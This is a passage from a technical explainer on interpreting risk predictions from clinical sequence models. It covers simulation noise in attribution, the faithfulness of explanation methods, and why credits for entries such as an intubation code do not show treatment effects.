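The order of the two codes also matters, and the record may list them in the wrong order. Procedures in MIMIC-IV have only a date, so two from the same day can appear in an order unrelated to when they were done. In a cardiac arrest, chest compressions usually start before anyone inserts a breathing tube. If the compressions had come first in the sequence, some of the intensive care risk attributed to the tube would probably have been attributed to them instead.

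Subtracting one risk from the next also requires both to be risks of the same outcome. In one curve from the supplement to Renc and colleagues' preprint, the risk of a prolonged stay suddenly drops although nothing had happened to the patient, because ARES had switched from estimating the chance of a stay beyond ten days to estimating the chance of one beyond fifteen. Subtraction would attribute a large drop in risk to whichever token arrived at the switch.

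### Why a high result can lower the risk

The Boston patient's lactate was higher than at least 80 per cent of the hospital's results, and yet it lowered the risk. This looks like a mistake, but it follows from how the simulations work. At the test token, the timeline contains a lactate test with no value, so each simulated future begins by drawing one. The risk at that point is an average over the possible results:

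r(test) = Σ p(q) × r(q)

where p(q) is the model's probability for result q, and r(q) is the risk once that result is in the record. Suppose the model gives a 50 per cent chance to a result in the top tenth, which would put the risk at 0.75, a 30 per cent chance to Q9, with a risk of 0.41, and a 20 per cent chance to anything lower, with a risk of 0.31. The average is 0.56. When Q9 arrives, it rules out the top tenth, and the risk falls to 0.41. These probabilities are invented, but if the published risks are accurate, something similar must have happened. With an average of 0.56 and a risk of 0.41 after Q9, some other result must lead to a risk above 0.56, and the top tenth is the obvious candidate.

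The rise at the test token has a different cause. Doctors tend to measure lactate when they are worried about a patient, so the presence of the test already signals higher risk. However, the test and its value share one chart time, so the risk of 0.56, computed before the model reads the value, doesn't match any moment at the bedside. A display that highlights tokens would give the lactate test 15 points, while one that highlights whole entries would give the lactate zero. Both are correct sums from the same curve, but they would leave a clinician with conflicting impressions.

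For every token, the risk before it arrives is the average of the risks that would follow each possible next token, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the expected change is zero. If the model gave a token probability p, its arrival can change the risk by at most 1 − p. A blood pressure reading with a probability of 95 per cent can therefore change the risk by at most 5 percentage points, however ill the patient is. Credit by arrival reflects what an entry adds to the earlier ones, so a vasopressor that those entries made almost certain gets almost no credit, even if the patient's survival depends on it.

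### How much of a jump is chance

So far we have treated 0.41 and 0.56 as the model's exact risks, but each is an estimate from 100 simulated futures. The standard error of a proportion p from N futures is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 0.049 at 0.41 and 0.050 at 0.56. If the futures at the two points are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.049² + 0.050²), or about 0.07, so the jump of 0.15 is only about two standard errors.

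If the true risk stayed constant near 50 per cent, sampling alone would move 3 or 4 steps in every 100 by 15 points or more, so a curve of nearly 1,000 tokens would contain 30 to 40 such jumps. The noise is smaller when the risk is near 0 or 100 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, the standard error of a step is about 4 points, and a chance jump of 15 would be rare.

A single estimate that happened to come out too high would produce both the rise and the fall after it, so the fall doesn't confirm the rise. A chance spike of this size is less likely when the test token is compared with both neighbours, at about 1 in 70 per token, but a curve of this length would still contain a dozen or so. ARES draws a 95 per cent band around each point, running from roughly 0.31 to 0.51 before the test and from 0.46 to 0.66 after it. The bands overlap, although they apply to single points and don't test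 the step between them. The account of the lactate above may well be right, but this curve is weak evidence for it.

The jump in risk at the breathing tube entry is much less likely to be sampling noise. The sampling error shrinks towards zero as the risk approaches 1.0, so a 30-point rise to that level would be about six standard errors.

More futures would settle the question. The table shows their effect on a curve of 1,000 tokens near 50 per cent risk. The third column gives the smallest jump that chance would produce only about once in the whole curve.

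| Futures per token | Standard error of one step | Smallest jump that stands out | Futures for the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 points | 23 points | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 7 points | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 2.3 points | 10 million |

With 10,000 futures per token, a jump of 0.15 would be more than 20 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, but the computation would be slow. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) generated 26.5 million futures for 7,907 hospital patients, 256 from each starting point, at an average of 104 seconds per patient, or about 0.03 seconds per future. At that speed, one patient's curve would take just under an hour with 100 futures per token and about three and a half days with 10,000. ETHOS is a different model and would run at a different speed, but 10,000 futures would still take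 about 100 times as long as 100. A hospital could reasonably use 100 futures for the curve and rerun only the two or three steps that a clinician asks about with 10,000.

Solo and colleagues offer a partial workaround called REACH, which forbids the outcome token and never has a higher variance than counting. Across 11 outcomes, REACH and a second estimator, SCOPE, matched the accuracy of counting over 100 simulated futures with 2.5 to 3.4 times fewer tokens in the median case and over 80 times fewer for the rarest outcomes. If a threefold saving carried over to single steps, it would reduce the standard error from 7 points to about 4.

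SCOPE adds up the probability of the outcome token at each step until the outcome occurs or the time runs out. The same set of futures can be used for any number of outcomes, which would suit a plot with several lines. But the sum can exceed 1, and for likely outcomes SCOPE is often noisier than counting the futures that contain the outcome. REACH has to regenerate every future that contains the outcome, which is nearly all of them once the risk of intensive care is close to 1.0. Both methods therefore help least where the Boston patient's risk is high, which is the part of the curve that matters most. Neither applies directly to a prolonged stay, because no single token marks one.

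### What changed since the last visit

Clinicians rarely want an attribution for every one of 1,000 tokens. Usually, somebody examined the patient in the morning, an alert goes off in the afternoon, and dozens or hundreds of entries have arrived in between. In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) set out to explain the rise between those two times with a few laboratory results or vital signs. They excluded drugs. Norepinephrine, for example, is associated with a high risk of death because doctors give it to patients in shock, although it lowers their risk. Their method selects only laboratory results and vital signs, so it would never highlight the vasopressor in the lactate example or the breathing tube.

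One of the methods they tried is the difference r(t) − r(t − 1), which they call a discrete time derivative. They point out that the credits add up and stay fixed as later entries arrive, but that the differences are noisy. Their model was a recurrent network that returns a risk directly, without simulating futures, so the noise came from jumps in the model's own output and more sampling would not have removed it. They instead retrained the network with a penalty, η Σ (r(t) − r(t − 1))², that discourages large steps. This removed much of the jitter and kept the curve's shape, though the absolute risks were lower. Smoothing this way makes the curve easier to read, but it changes the model being explained.

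Their best method was a version of Integrated Gradients whose baseline is the patient's own record, with every result since the clinician's last visit replaced by the latest value from before that visit. For example, if a patient's temperature is 99 °F at noon, 100.1 at one o'clock, 100.2 at two and 100.9 at three, and the clinician last visited at half past one, the baseline temperatures are 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. The credits divide up the difference between the risk for the real record and the risk for the baseline, in which nothing changed after half past one.

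The baseline contains the same tests at the same times as the real record, so the method attributes no risk to the ordering of a test, only to the change in its value. For the Boston patient's lactate, this would remove the 15 points at the test token. It would also remove any real warning in the decision to test. The clinician who ordered the test already knows about that warning, but a colleague on the next shift may not.

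Hardt and colleagues tested their methods on records from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston database. An alert went off if a patient's risk of death rose by at least half, to 0.2 or more, between 12 and 24 hours after admission. For 40 alerts, an intensive care doctor and two medical students judged whether each method's top three results were signs that the patient had got worse. They accepted 57 per cent of the results chosen with the patient's own baseline, 40 per cent of those chosen by smoothed differences, 33 per cent of those chosen by attention, and 24 per cent of a random selection. They also accepted 52 per cent of those chosen by simple statistics on how often each abnormal result goes with death, which need no neural network.

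The test covered 40 alerts, so most of these margins are uncertain. The intervals for the best method (47 to 68 per cent) and for smoothed differences (30 to 50 per cent) overlap slightly. The test measured plausibility but could not measure faithfulness, because one model raised the alerts and other models explained them.

A second test used a task with known correct answers. The team trained the models to detect acute kidney injury, which they defined by creatinine and urine output, so a correct explanation had to rank one of those two first. The method that used the patient's own baseline did so in 55 of 100 cases, smoothed differences in 47, and random guessing in 10. Even the best method therefore ranked an irrelevant measurement first almost half the time.

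One case shows what the personal baseline adds. The risk for a patient with presumed sepsis rose from 62 to 86 per cent. The method picked out a diastolic blood pressure of 55 and a mean pressure of 74, neither low enough on its own to require emergency action. They had been 72 and 95 for several hours before, and the reviewers accepted both new readings as evidence of a real change. A simpler statistical method picked out an oxygen saturation of 100 per cent, probably because patients on ventilators often have that reading.

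Interest in explaining changes has since spread outside medicine. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (2026) applies it to data-centre sensors, using an earlier method that attributes the difference between two adjacent predictions to the inputs. To reduce computation, it produces a new explanation only when one is needed and displays the old one until then. A hospital ward that recomputes risks all day would have the same computational burden.

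### Surprising entries

The bound of 1 − p suggests a shortcut. If an entry can move the risk only when the model gave it a low probability, one could highlight the improbable entries and skip the simulations. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying surprise in clinical care*, do this with a transformer that they trained on hospital stays from MIMIC-IV. They define the informativeness of a token as

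I(token) = −log₂ p(token | earlier tokens)

An entry with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about 10 bits. Surprisal adds up over tokens, so if a model gave a lactate test a probability of 25 per cent and then gave the token Q9 a probability of 10 per cent, the entry would have 2 + 3.3 = 5.3 bits. A single pass through the record gives the values for every token, without sampling noise.

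Informativeness is not tied to an outcome and has no sign, so a surprising recovery scores as high as an equally surprising collapse. Burkhart and colleagues give three reasons for a high score: the patient changed unexpectedly, a clinician did something unusual, or somebody made a typing error. Their examples include all three. In a woman of about 73 who later died of septic shock, the model marked high blood carbon dioxide and a delirium assessment done while she was nearly comatose. In another patient, it marked pressure-sore risk scores that looked implausibly good.

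The model also missed important entries for a man of about 60 who turned out to have acute leukaemia and a heart attack. It highlighted his low lymphocytes but not his very low neutrophils or a troponin in the top tenth, a standard sign of heart damage. An entry that the model can predict gets no highlight, however serious it is, which may explain these omissions.

To test whether the scores matter for prediction, the paper deletes some events from the first 24 hours of records for patients who went to intensive care, then predicts death in hospital from the rest. The AUROC was 0.869 with the full record. It fell to 0.823 after deleting the most informative 40 per cent of events, 0.859 after deleting the least informative 40 per cent, and 0.861 after deleting 40 per cent at random. The high scores do seem to pick out events that matter for the prediction. The low scores did not identify events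 that were any safer to delete than a random selection, although the paper concludes that a fraction of uninformative events can safely be deleted.

An event's informativeness is less closely connected to a change in risk. A transformer represents the record so far as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space, and each new token moves that position. Burkhart and colleagues found that the total length of the path an event traces is almost perfectly proportional to its informativeness, with an R² of 0.997. Both quantities are sums over the event's tokens, so an event with many tokens scores high on both. For single tokens, the R² was only 0.212. A prediction made after the event would use the end point of the path, and they found no strong linear relationship between an event's informativeness and the net distance from the starting point to the end point. The Boston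 patient's lactate would be an example if the two jumps were real, because the risk estimate rose 15 points, fell 15 points and ended where it began.

### Heatmaps beside a risk curve

Another approach is to draw the risk curve and explain selected points on it with a method from the previous section. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (Rucks, Korlakov and colleagues, 2026) does this for 891 patients in Düsseldorf who had received blood stem cells from a donor. Every day for 100 days, the model uses 22 laboratory tests from the previous 14 days and five facts such as age and diagnosis to estimate the patient's risk of dying within the next week. A heatmap shows how much each test contributed on each day. The contributions come from Integrated Gradients, followed by a step that scores each day and each test separately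 and multiplies the two scores.

The curve has no simulation noise, since the network outputs the risk directly. The shaded band comes from five networks trained on different subsets of the patients. A narrow band means the networks agree, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

One patient's risk rose twice, on days 5 to 13 and days 52 to 68, and the patient died on day 69. In the heatmap for day 13, the highest credits went to lactate dehydrogenase, which leaks from damaged tissue, and creatinine, a measure of kidney function. By day 68, the highest credits went to two enzymes associated with the liver and bile ducts. Although the two rises look similar on the risk curve, the heatmaps suggest different causes. However, each heatmap explains the risk on one day, not the rise before it, so a test that had been abnormal for weeks could receive the most credit without having contributed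 to the rise. The team also averaged and rescaled the credits, so they no longer add up to the risk or to any change in it.

A physician with more than 30 years of experience in transplants reviewed 20 cases and found the highlighted results generally plausible, though he often looked at different ones himself. The networks relied heavily on urea and total protein, while he paid more attention to white cells and platelets, especially when he suspected a relapse. During the first rise in the patient whose risk climbed twice, the estimated risk of death within a week passed 70 per cent, but he would still have given the patient a good chance. Rucks and colleagues present this as the model detecting deterioration before the physician did. But the patient lived for another eight weeks, so the physician's judgement was better on whether the patient would die within a week. A 70 per cent forecast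 should be wrong three times in ten, and a single case cannot show whether the model or the physician is generally more accurate.

Another patient died early after the transplant, although no model had estimated the risk at more than 18 per cent. The physician reviewed the same laboratory results and also found nothing alarming. The 22 tests showed no clear sign of what caused the death, so there was no rise in predicted risk to explain with a heatmap.

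## Whether an attribution is true to the model

The transplant physician in Düsseldorf could say the highlighted results looked sensible, but he couldn't tell whether the networks had relied on them. An attribution is plausible if it agrees with what clinicians already believe, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model arrived at its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates the two and warns that confusing them is dangerous.

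An attribution can be plausible to doctors without being faithful to the model, or faithful without being plausible. A display that highlighted the lactate for every high-risk patient would satisfy many doctors, even if the model ignored lactate. The 2020 paper gives a similar example, in which a second program learns from human explanations to write a fluent reason for each of the first model's decisions, though the reason need not reflect how the first model made the decision. Some diagnoses received credit in Delphi-2M's attributions partly because they came from hospital records, which looks odd to a doctor but seems to be faithful to the model. A plausible but unfaithful attribution is worse, because it hides problems that an odd but faithful one would show the doctor.

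A clinician can judge an attribution's plausibility by reading it, but researchers have to test its faithfulness to the model indirectly, because nobody can directly observe a large network's reasoning. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

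### Deleting the top-ranked entries

If the credits are right, removing the entries with the most credit should change the risk more than removing those with the least. The usual test removes entries one by one from most credit to least, records the risk after each removal, and repeats this in the reverse order. In the lactate example, Shapley values give the vasopressor 17.5 points and the lactate 7.5. Deleting the vasopressor first takes the risk from 30 to 15 and then to 5 per cent, while deleting the lactate first takes it from 30 to 25 and then to 5. After one deletion, the vasopressor-first curve is 10 points lower than the other, which supports the ranking. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which introduces a method for language models, uses the area between the two curves as one of its measures.

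The deletion test can mislead when a record holds the same fact twice. In the earlier case of a vasopressor recorded as both a prescription and a dose, Shapley values attribute 9.2 points to each of the two entries and 6.7 to the lactate. But deleting the prescription alone leaves the risk unchanged, while deleting the lactate lowers it by 5 points. After one deletion, a ranking with the lactate first therefore scores better on the test, although the model depends far more on the drug.

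Deletion also creates records unlike any in the training data, which may itself change the predicted risk. One solution is to delete the top-ranked entries from every record, train a new model on what remains, and measure how much accuracy it loses. The HETA paper also ran this check, and it ranked the methods in the same order. But a new model can learn to use the dose once the prescription is gone, so the check measures how much information the deleted entries held, which isn't quite the same as how much the original model relied on them.

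The test is also somewhat circular. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that if the score is the change in predicted probability, the best method should in theory be one that computes its credits by blanking out tokens, because it measures the same thing as the test. The paper instead deletes 5 per cent of the tokens at a time and counts how often the predicted class flips. This would work poorly for predicting death in hospital, since nearly all patients start in the "survives" class and would stay there whichever tokens one deleted.

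### Randomising, comparing and retraining

Another test replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the credits. A model with random weights has learned nothing about shock, so if the lactate and the vasopressor still rank highest, their rank must come from the record or the method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list failures of such checks among the common weaknesses of attribution methods. Passing the test proves little, because credits that change after the weights are randomized may still have been wrong beforehand.

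Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). They trace many such disagreements to unstated choices in the methods, such as the baseline. Two methods can therefore disagree and both be right, as when deletion gives the lactate 5 points and Shapley values give it 7.5.

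Agreement between two attribution methods is also weak evidence that they are true to the model, because both can share a bias, for example towards entries that appear many times. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* compares Shapley values with attention weights and takes their agreement as support for the explanations. Both emphasise heart rate, mean arterial pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate. They agree less on glucose, white cells, breathing rate and temperature, and attention sometimes favours vital signs that staff record often. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, a study of radiotherapy risk in breast cancer, adds deletion tests because methods can agree through a shared bias.

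The radiotherapy study also checked stability by running SHAP and LIME five times each on the same model. SHAP is the usual software for Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of one record. Both methods draw random samples, so the credit they assign to each entry varies from run to run.

Retraining the model can also change its attributions. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found that retraining could reverse the importance ranking of some features in 68 per cent of them. This tends to happen when two features carry nearly the same information, as a prescription and a dose do, because one training run can produce a model that relies on the prescription and the next a model that relies on the dose. Caraker and colleagues also gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of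 such features can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair.

Each ranking can still be faithful to its own model, even if the order changes after retraining. Because the order can change, a hospital shouldn't treat it as a fact about its patients. Averaging the importances over 25 or more models brings the reversals below 1 per cent, but the average describes the group of models rather than the single model that scores patients on the ward.

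### Explaining an imitator

Researchers can reduce the computation Shapley values require by training a small model, called a surrogate, to imitate the large one and explaining the surrogate instead. For the attributions to be true to the large model, they must be true to the surrogate, and the surrogate must behave like the large model.

Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this in *X-FEMR* for CLMBR-T-Base, a transformer with 141 million parameters trained on 2.57 million patient records from Stanford. They ran it on EHRSHOT, a public set of Stanford records, to predict at the end of the day of admission whether a patient would stay at least seven days and whether they would later go to intensive care. They then trained two versions of a three-layer transformer, one on CLMBR's yes-or-no predictions, with a cut-off at 50 per cent, and the other on its probabilities.

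The intensive care results depend on very few patients. Of 4,868 patients, 213 went to intensive care, and CLMBR's precision and recall imply that it flagged 48 patients, 15 of them correctly. The surrogate's accuracy figures imply a test set of about 487 patients. The version that learned from yes-or-no answers reproduced one of four flags. The version that learned from probabilities reproduced none, so its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0, but there were at most two flags to reproduce. It ranked the patients better than the other version, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.82, so the zero may only mean that its probabilities stayed below the cut-off. With so few patients, neither figure is strong evidence of how well it imitates CLMBR.

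Long stays were more common. The yes-or-no surrogate was right for 77 per cent of test patients. Its precision and recall imply that about 18 per cent of them had a positive label, so a surrogate that never predicted a long stay would have been right for about 82 per cent. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe the approximation as close, pointing out that the surrogate's area under the precision-recall curve, 0.44, is higher than CLMBR's 0.42. But CLMBR's figure measures how well it predicted real stays, while the surrogate's seems to measure how well it predicted CLMBR's answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the two models behave alike. The paper does list the mismatch between the surrogate and CLMBR as a limitation.

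Huang and colleagues computed Shapley values on the yes-or-no surrogate and compared the most influential events, about 15 per test patient, with a list of clinically validated events. For intensive care, the list contained the kinds of measurement used in NEWS, and for long stays it also included diagnoses. The list included 31 per cent of the highlighted events for long stays (2,257 of 7,296) and 27 per cent for intensive care (1,985 of 7,305). They conclude that the explanations align well with clinical knowledge.

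The 31 per cent is hard to interpret because the paper gives no chance level, which depends on how common the validated events are in the records. Heart rate alone makes up 806 of the highlighted events for long stays, and four vital signs make up four-fifths of the validated ones. Nurses record vital signs many times a day. Highlighting 15 entries per patient at random would give about the same ratio if validated events were 30 per cent of all entries, but only about a third of it if they were 10 per cent. The ratio is also based on how often an event appears, regardless of how much credit it received.

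With little extra work, the team could add a control by drawing 15 random entries per patient, or by repeating the analysis on a surrogate with random weights, and report the ratio for each. Even a ratio well above chance would be evidence only that the attributions are plausible, because the list contains what clinicians already believe.

### BERT-LER and its asthma predictors

Du and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients directly to their prediction model, BERT-LER, so they needed no surrogate. They pretrained the model to fill in hidden codes, using about half of a database of 75 million patients, and drew their asthma patients from the other half. In the main task, the model predicted whether patients whose asthma had been under control for a year would lose control in the next. It reached an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.65 for XGBoost.

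The top predictors included codes for asthma severity, reliever inhalers such as albuterol, controller inhalers that combine a steroid with a long-acting drug, the anti-inflammatory drug montelukast, and obesity. These look sensible (inhalers are presumably a sign of troublesome asthma rather than its cause), and Du and colleagues stress that the predictors match known risk factors and the top predictors of two other models.

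Some of this agreement probably comes from the definition of the outcome. A patient counted as having lost control if, in the follow-up year, they received six or more reliever prescriptions, moved up to stronger treatment, or had two outpatient visits with an asthma code. Someone who already collects a few relievers a year is likely to collect more. The attribution to albuterol may therefore accurately describe a model that partly predicts prescriptions, while a clinician would assume the model predicts breathlessness.

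Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) also ranked high. Du and colleagues explain this by its overlap with asthma, but their study excluded patients with COPD, so some codes presumably got past the filter. The high ranking may have been a sign of a fault in the data, but it was easy to accept as a medical finding because it was plausible.

In a second analysis, of anaemia, high red-cell measurements counted towards a normal result, while being female, very young or very old, or having a gut disorder counted towards an abnormal one. Hydroxyurea also counted towards an abnormal result, though Du and colleagues found limited evidence to support this. But hydroxyurea suppresses the bone marrow, and doctors prescribe it for sickle cell disease, which causes anaemia. The attribution may well be faithful to the model, and a haematologist might not find it surprising.

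Each laboratory test gets a single credit for the test and its value together, so a high credit could come from the result or from the fact that somebody ordered the test. Du and colleagues warn that the credit may partly reflect where and why the test was done, because doctors order some panels mainly for hospital inpatients and others in routine outpatient care. To separate the effect of the result from the effect of ordering the test, they built a version of the model that keeps the test tokens but removes their values. The table gives the AUROC of this version, the full model and a model that uses only diagnoses.

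| Outcome | Full model | Tests without values | Diagnoses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 0.910 | 0.787 | 0.688 |
| Low sodium | 0.867 | 0.698 | 0.63 |
| Low platelets | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.708 |
| Intensive care admission | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Loss of asthma control | 0.682 | 0.676 | 0.622 |
| Asthma exacerbation | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.665 |

Values matter a great deal for anaemia and sodium, where the outcome is itself a test result. For loss of asthma control they add 0.006, and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. The version without values scores 0.054 higher than the diagnosis-only model, although drugs and procedures may account for much of that difference.

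This comparison measures how much the values help prediction across all patients. It can't divide the credit for one patient's blood urea test between the order and the result, and it doesn't test whether Integrated Gradients describes the model correctly. Du and colleagues say their validation is qualitative and leave formal tests of faithfulness and stability to future work.

### Questions that credits cannot answer

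Even an exactly computed attribution may not answer the clinician's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this for every method that is both complete and linear in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024). A method is complete if its credits add up to the whole change from the baseline risk, and linear if its credits for a sum of two models are the sums of its credits for each model. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

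Suppose a patient's lactate is 4 mmol/L, the baseline is 1 mmol/L, and all other entries match the baseline. In model A, the risk is 5 per cent at a lactate of 1 and rises steadily to 15 per cent at 4. In model B, it also starts at 5 per cent, but climbs to 20 per cent at 3 and falls back to 15 per cent at 4. Lactate gets 10 percentage points of credit in both models, because completeness requires the credits to sum to the change in risk and only lactate has changed. Lowering the lactate to 3.5 would reduce the estimate to about 13 per cent in model A but raise it to 17.5 per cent in model B. The credit is the same for both models, so a clinician can't use it to tell whether the estimate would fall.

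The theorem generalises this. For certain questions about a model's behaviour, any rule for turning credits into a yes or no has guaranteed rates of correct yeses and correct noes that add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. The questions include how the output responds to small changes in an input, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and which change would lead to a better prediction. In experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues also found that standard methods often did little better than guessing.

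The proof requires inputs that can vary continuously and a class of models rich enough to contain pairs such as A and B. Neural networks easily meet the second condition, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere and the credit reveals it. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a sequence of codes, which can't vary continuously, but the same problem arises with ARES's tenths. If the baseline is the average over all ten, the credit for Q9 gives the risk at Q9 relative to that average but doesn't determine the risk at Q8.

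The theorem limits what a reader can infer from the credits. Caraker and colleagues misread it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both properties.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. To find out whether a lactate of 3.5 would lower the estimate, one can enter 3.5 and compare the new estimate with the original. For ARES, one would replace Q9 with Q8 and simulate enough new futures to keep the noise small. Each test answers only one narrow question about the model.

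Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start with all the models that the reader considers possible and keep those that give the patient's predicted risk. They call an explanation informative if the models in this group that would also give the same explanation can behave in fewer ways on other patients than the whole group can. By this definition, Shapley values are uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, however deep, and informative when the reader knows that the tree is shallow.

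Extra knowledge makes the credit useful in the lactate example in the same way. Suppose the developer guarantees that the risk changes by at most 4 points per unit of lactate. This rules out Model B, whose risk climbs 15 points in 2 units. If the risk is 15 per cent at a lactate of 4 and the credit is 10 points, the clinician can work out that the risk is 5 per cent at the baseline of 1. The guarantee then puts the risk at 3.5 between 13 and 15 per cent, so the estimate can't rise if the lactate falls to 3.5. Without the credit, the range would be 13 to 17 per cent.

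It is hard to guarantee that an attribution is true to the model when the model is a large transformer. Decision trees look more promising, but the result for shallow trees covers only a single tree, and XGBoost's many small trees can together behave like a very deep one.

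## Attribution and causation

Even if the attribution for the Boston patient is exactly true to the model, and the breathing tube code accounts for most of the jump in predicted intensive care risk, a clinician can't tell from this whether the tube helped the patient. The attribution only describes how the model calculated the risk.

Three questions are easy to confuse at this point.

| Question | How to find out |
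|---|---|
| Why did the model give this score? | Compute an attribution |
| What score would the model give a different record? | Change the record and run the model again |
| What would happen to the patient if doctors did something different? | Compare similar patients under each option, ideally in a randomised trial |

An attribution explains the score. It can help somewhat to predict the score for a different record, but running the model on that record is safer, given the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. It is evidence about what a treatment would do to the patient only under conditions that clinical models rarely meet.

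Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, write the two targets side by side. A predictive attribution divides up

f(x) − f_base

which is the score for the patient's record x minus the baseline score. A treatment effect is

E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x]

where Y(a₁) is what would happen to the patient under one treatment, Y(a₀) is what would happen under the alternative, and E averages over patients with record x. The model doesn't appear in the formula for the treatment effect, and the patient's outcome doesn't appear in the formula for the attribution. An entry can therefore get a large credit because it stands in for something else, and a treatment that works can get almost none.

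Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give an example from outside medicine. Suppose each extra hour of study raises a student's grade. A teacher who knows only the grades can estimate how long each student studied, and a higher grade correctly raises the estimate. But if the teacher adds a few points to a grade, the student hasn't studied any longer. Similarly, a drug that only cleared lactate from the blood would lower the estimated risk of death without necessarily helping the patient's circulation.

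### A cohort of 10,000 patients

In medicine, attributions often differ from treatment effects because of confounding by indication, which makes a treatment look harmful when sicker patients are more likely to receive it. The following numbers are invented.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, intubated | 1,800 | 540 | 30% |
| Severe, not intubated | 200 | 120 | 60% |
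| Mild, intubated | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Mild, not intubated | 7,800 | 156 | 2% |

If severe patients with and without a tube were otherwise alike, and the same was true of mild patients, then the tube halved the risk of death in both groups.

Suppose a model's training records contain the tube's code but nothing about severity. Of the 2,000 intubated patients, 542 (27.1 per cent) died, as did 276 (3.5 per cent) of the other 8,000. The average risk is 8.2 per cent, so a model that fits these data perfectly attributes +18.9 percentage points of risk to the tube for any patient who has one.

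If doctors intubated everyone, 600 severe patients and 80 mild ones would die, or 6.8 per cent of the cohort. If they intubated no one, 1,200 severe patients and 160 mild ones would die, or 13.6 per cent. If a hospital took the credit of +18.9 as a sign of harm and stopped intubating patients, deaths would rise from 818 to 1,360. The model's 3.5 per cent is the risk among patients whom doctors did not intubate, most of whom were mildly ill, so it is not the risk that the intubated patients would have had without a tube.

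When severity is added to the model's inputs, the model predicts 30 per cent for a severe, intubated patient. Deleting the tube's code raises the prediction to 60 per cent, so the tube gets a credit of −30 points. The credit has changed sign because the model has one more input, although the patients, the treatment and the deaths are the same as before.

Not every method gives the tube a credit of −30, or even a negative credit. The table compares the methods on the same severe patient and model.

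| Method | Credit for the tube |
|---|---|
| Deletion | −30.0 points |
| Shapley value, with missing inputs drawn from all patients | −12.7 points |
| Shapley value, with missing inputs drawn from patients who match on the known ones | +8.0 points |
| Credit by arrival, severity recorded first | −3.0 points |
| Credit by arrival, tube recorded first | +18.9 points |

Credit by arrival assigns each entry the change in estimated risk when it is added to the record. If the record already shows that the patient is severely ill, the model estimates the risk at 33 per cent and the probability of a tube at 90 per cent, so adding the tube's code lowers the risk estimate only to 30 per cent. If the code arrives first, it is the model's only evidence of severity, and the estimate rises from 8.2 to 27.1 per cent. The code's Shapley value, +8.0 percentage points, is the average of the changes in these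 two orders.

All five credits are calculated correctly from a model that predicts perfectly within each group. Only deletion gives the tube's effect on a severe patient, a 30-point fall in the risk of death.

### Causes of the output

The two Shapley values differ because there are two ways to fill in the inputs missing from each subset. The original paper on SHAP proposed drawing them from cases that match on the known inputs, and used draws from all cases as a convenient approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that drawing from all cases is the right method.

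A model can have two inputs that always have the same value and an output that depends only on the first. For example, every prescription for a drug might come with a record of the dose, while the model uses only the prescription. If an attribution method removes an entry and draws its replacement from patients who match on the remaining entries, the prescription and the dose each get half the credit, although the model does not use the dose. If it draws the replacement from all patients, the prescription gets all the credit.

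They argue that the inputs to a program cause its output. To find out what one input does, one sets it by hand and leaves the others as they would have been. Drawing from all patients does this. They use separate symbols for a patient's true characteristics and for the values that go into the program, so the calculation doesn't require knowledge of what causes what in the patient, nor can it provide any. They state that the output in their causal diagram is not a property of the outside world.

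In the cohort, entering the tube's code into the model without severity makes the program return 27.1 per cent instead of 3.5. This is a true causal statement, but only about the program, and anyone can check it by running the program. The terminology makes this easy to forget. As Sarpong and Commey note, the version that draws from all cases is also called "interventional", and a doctor could reasonably take an intervention to mean a treatment.

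Drawing from all patients can combine entries that never occur together, producing impossible records like those mentioned earlier. This problem doesn't arise in the cohort, where all four combinations exist. In a timeline with hundreds of tokens, a hospital may have to choose between credits that include the model's behaviour on impossible records and credits that give weight to entries the model ignores.

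*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) tries to build causal knowledge into the calculation. In the cohort, severe illness leads doctors to use a tube, but the tube doesn't make a mild illness severe. Setting severity in the calculation therefore also changes the probability of a tube, as it would on the ward, while setting the tube doesn't change severity. This gives the tube −2.2 points and severity +24.0. The tube's credit has the right sign but is much smaller than its effect of −30, because the credits still have to add up to the difference between this patient's score and the average. The method also requires someone to supply the causal diagram.

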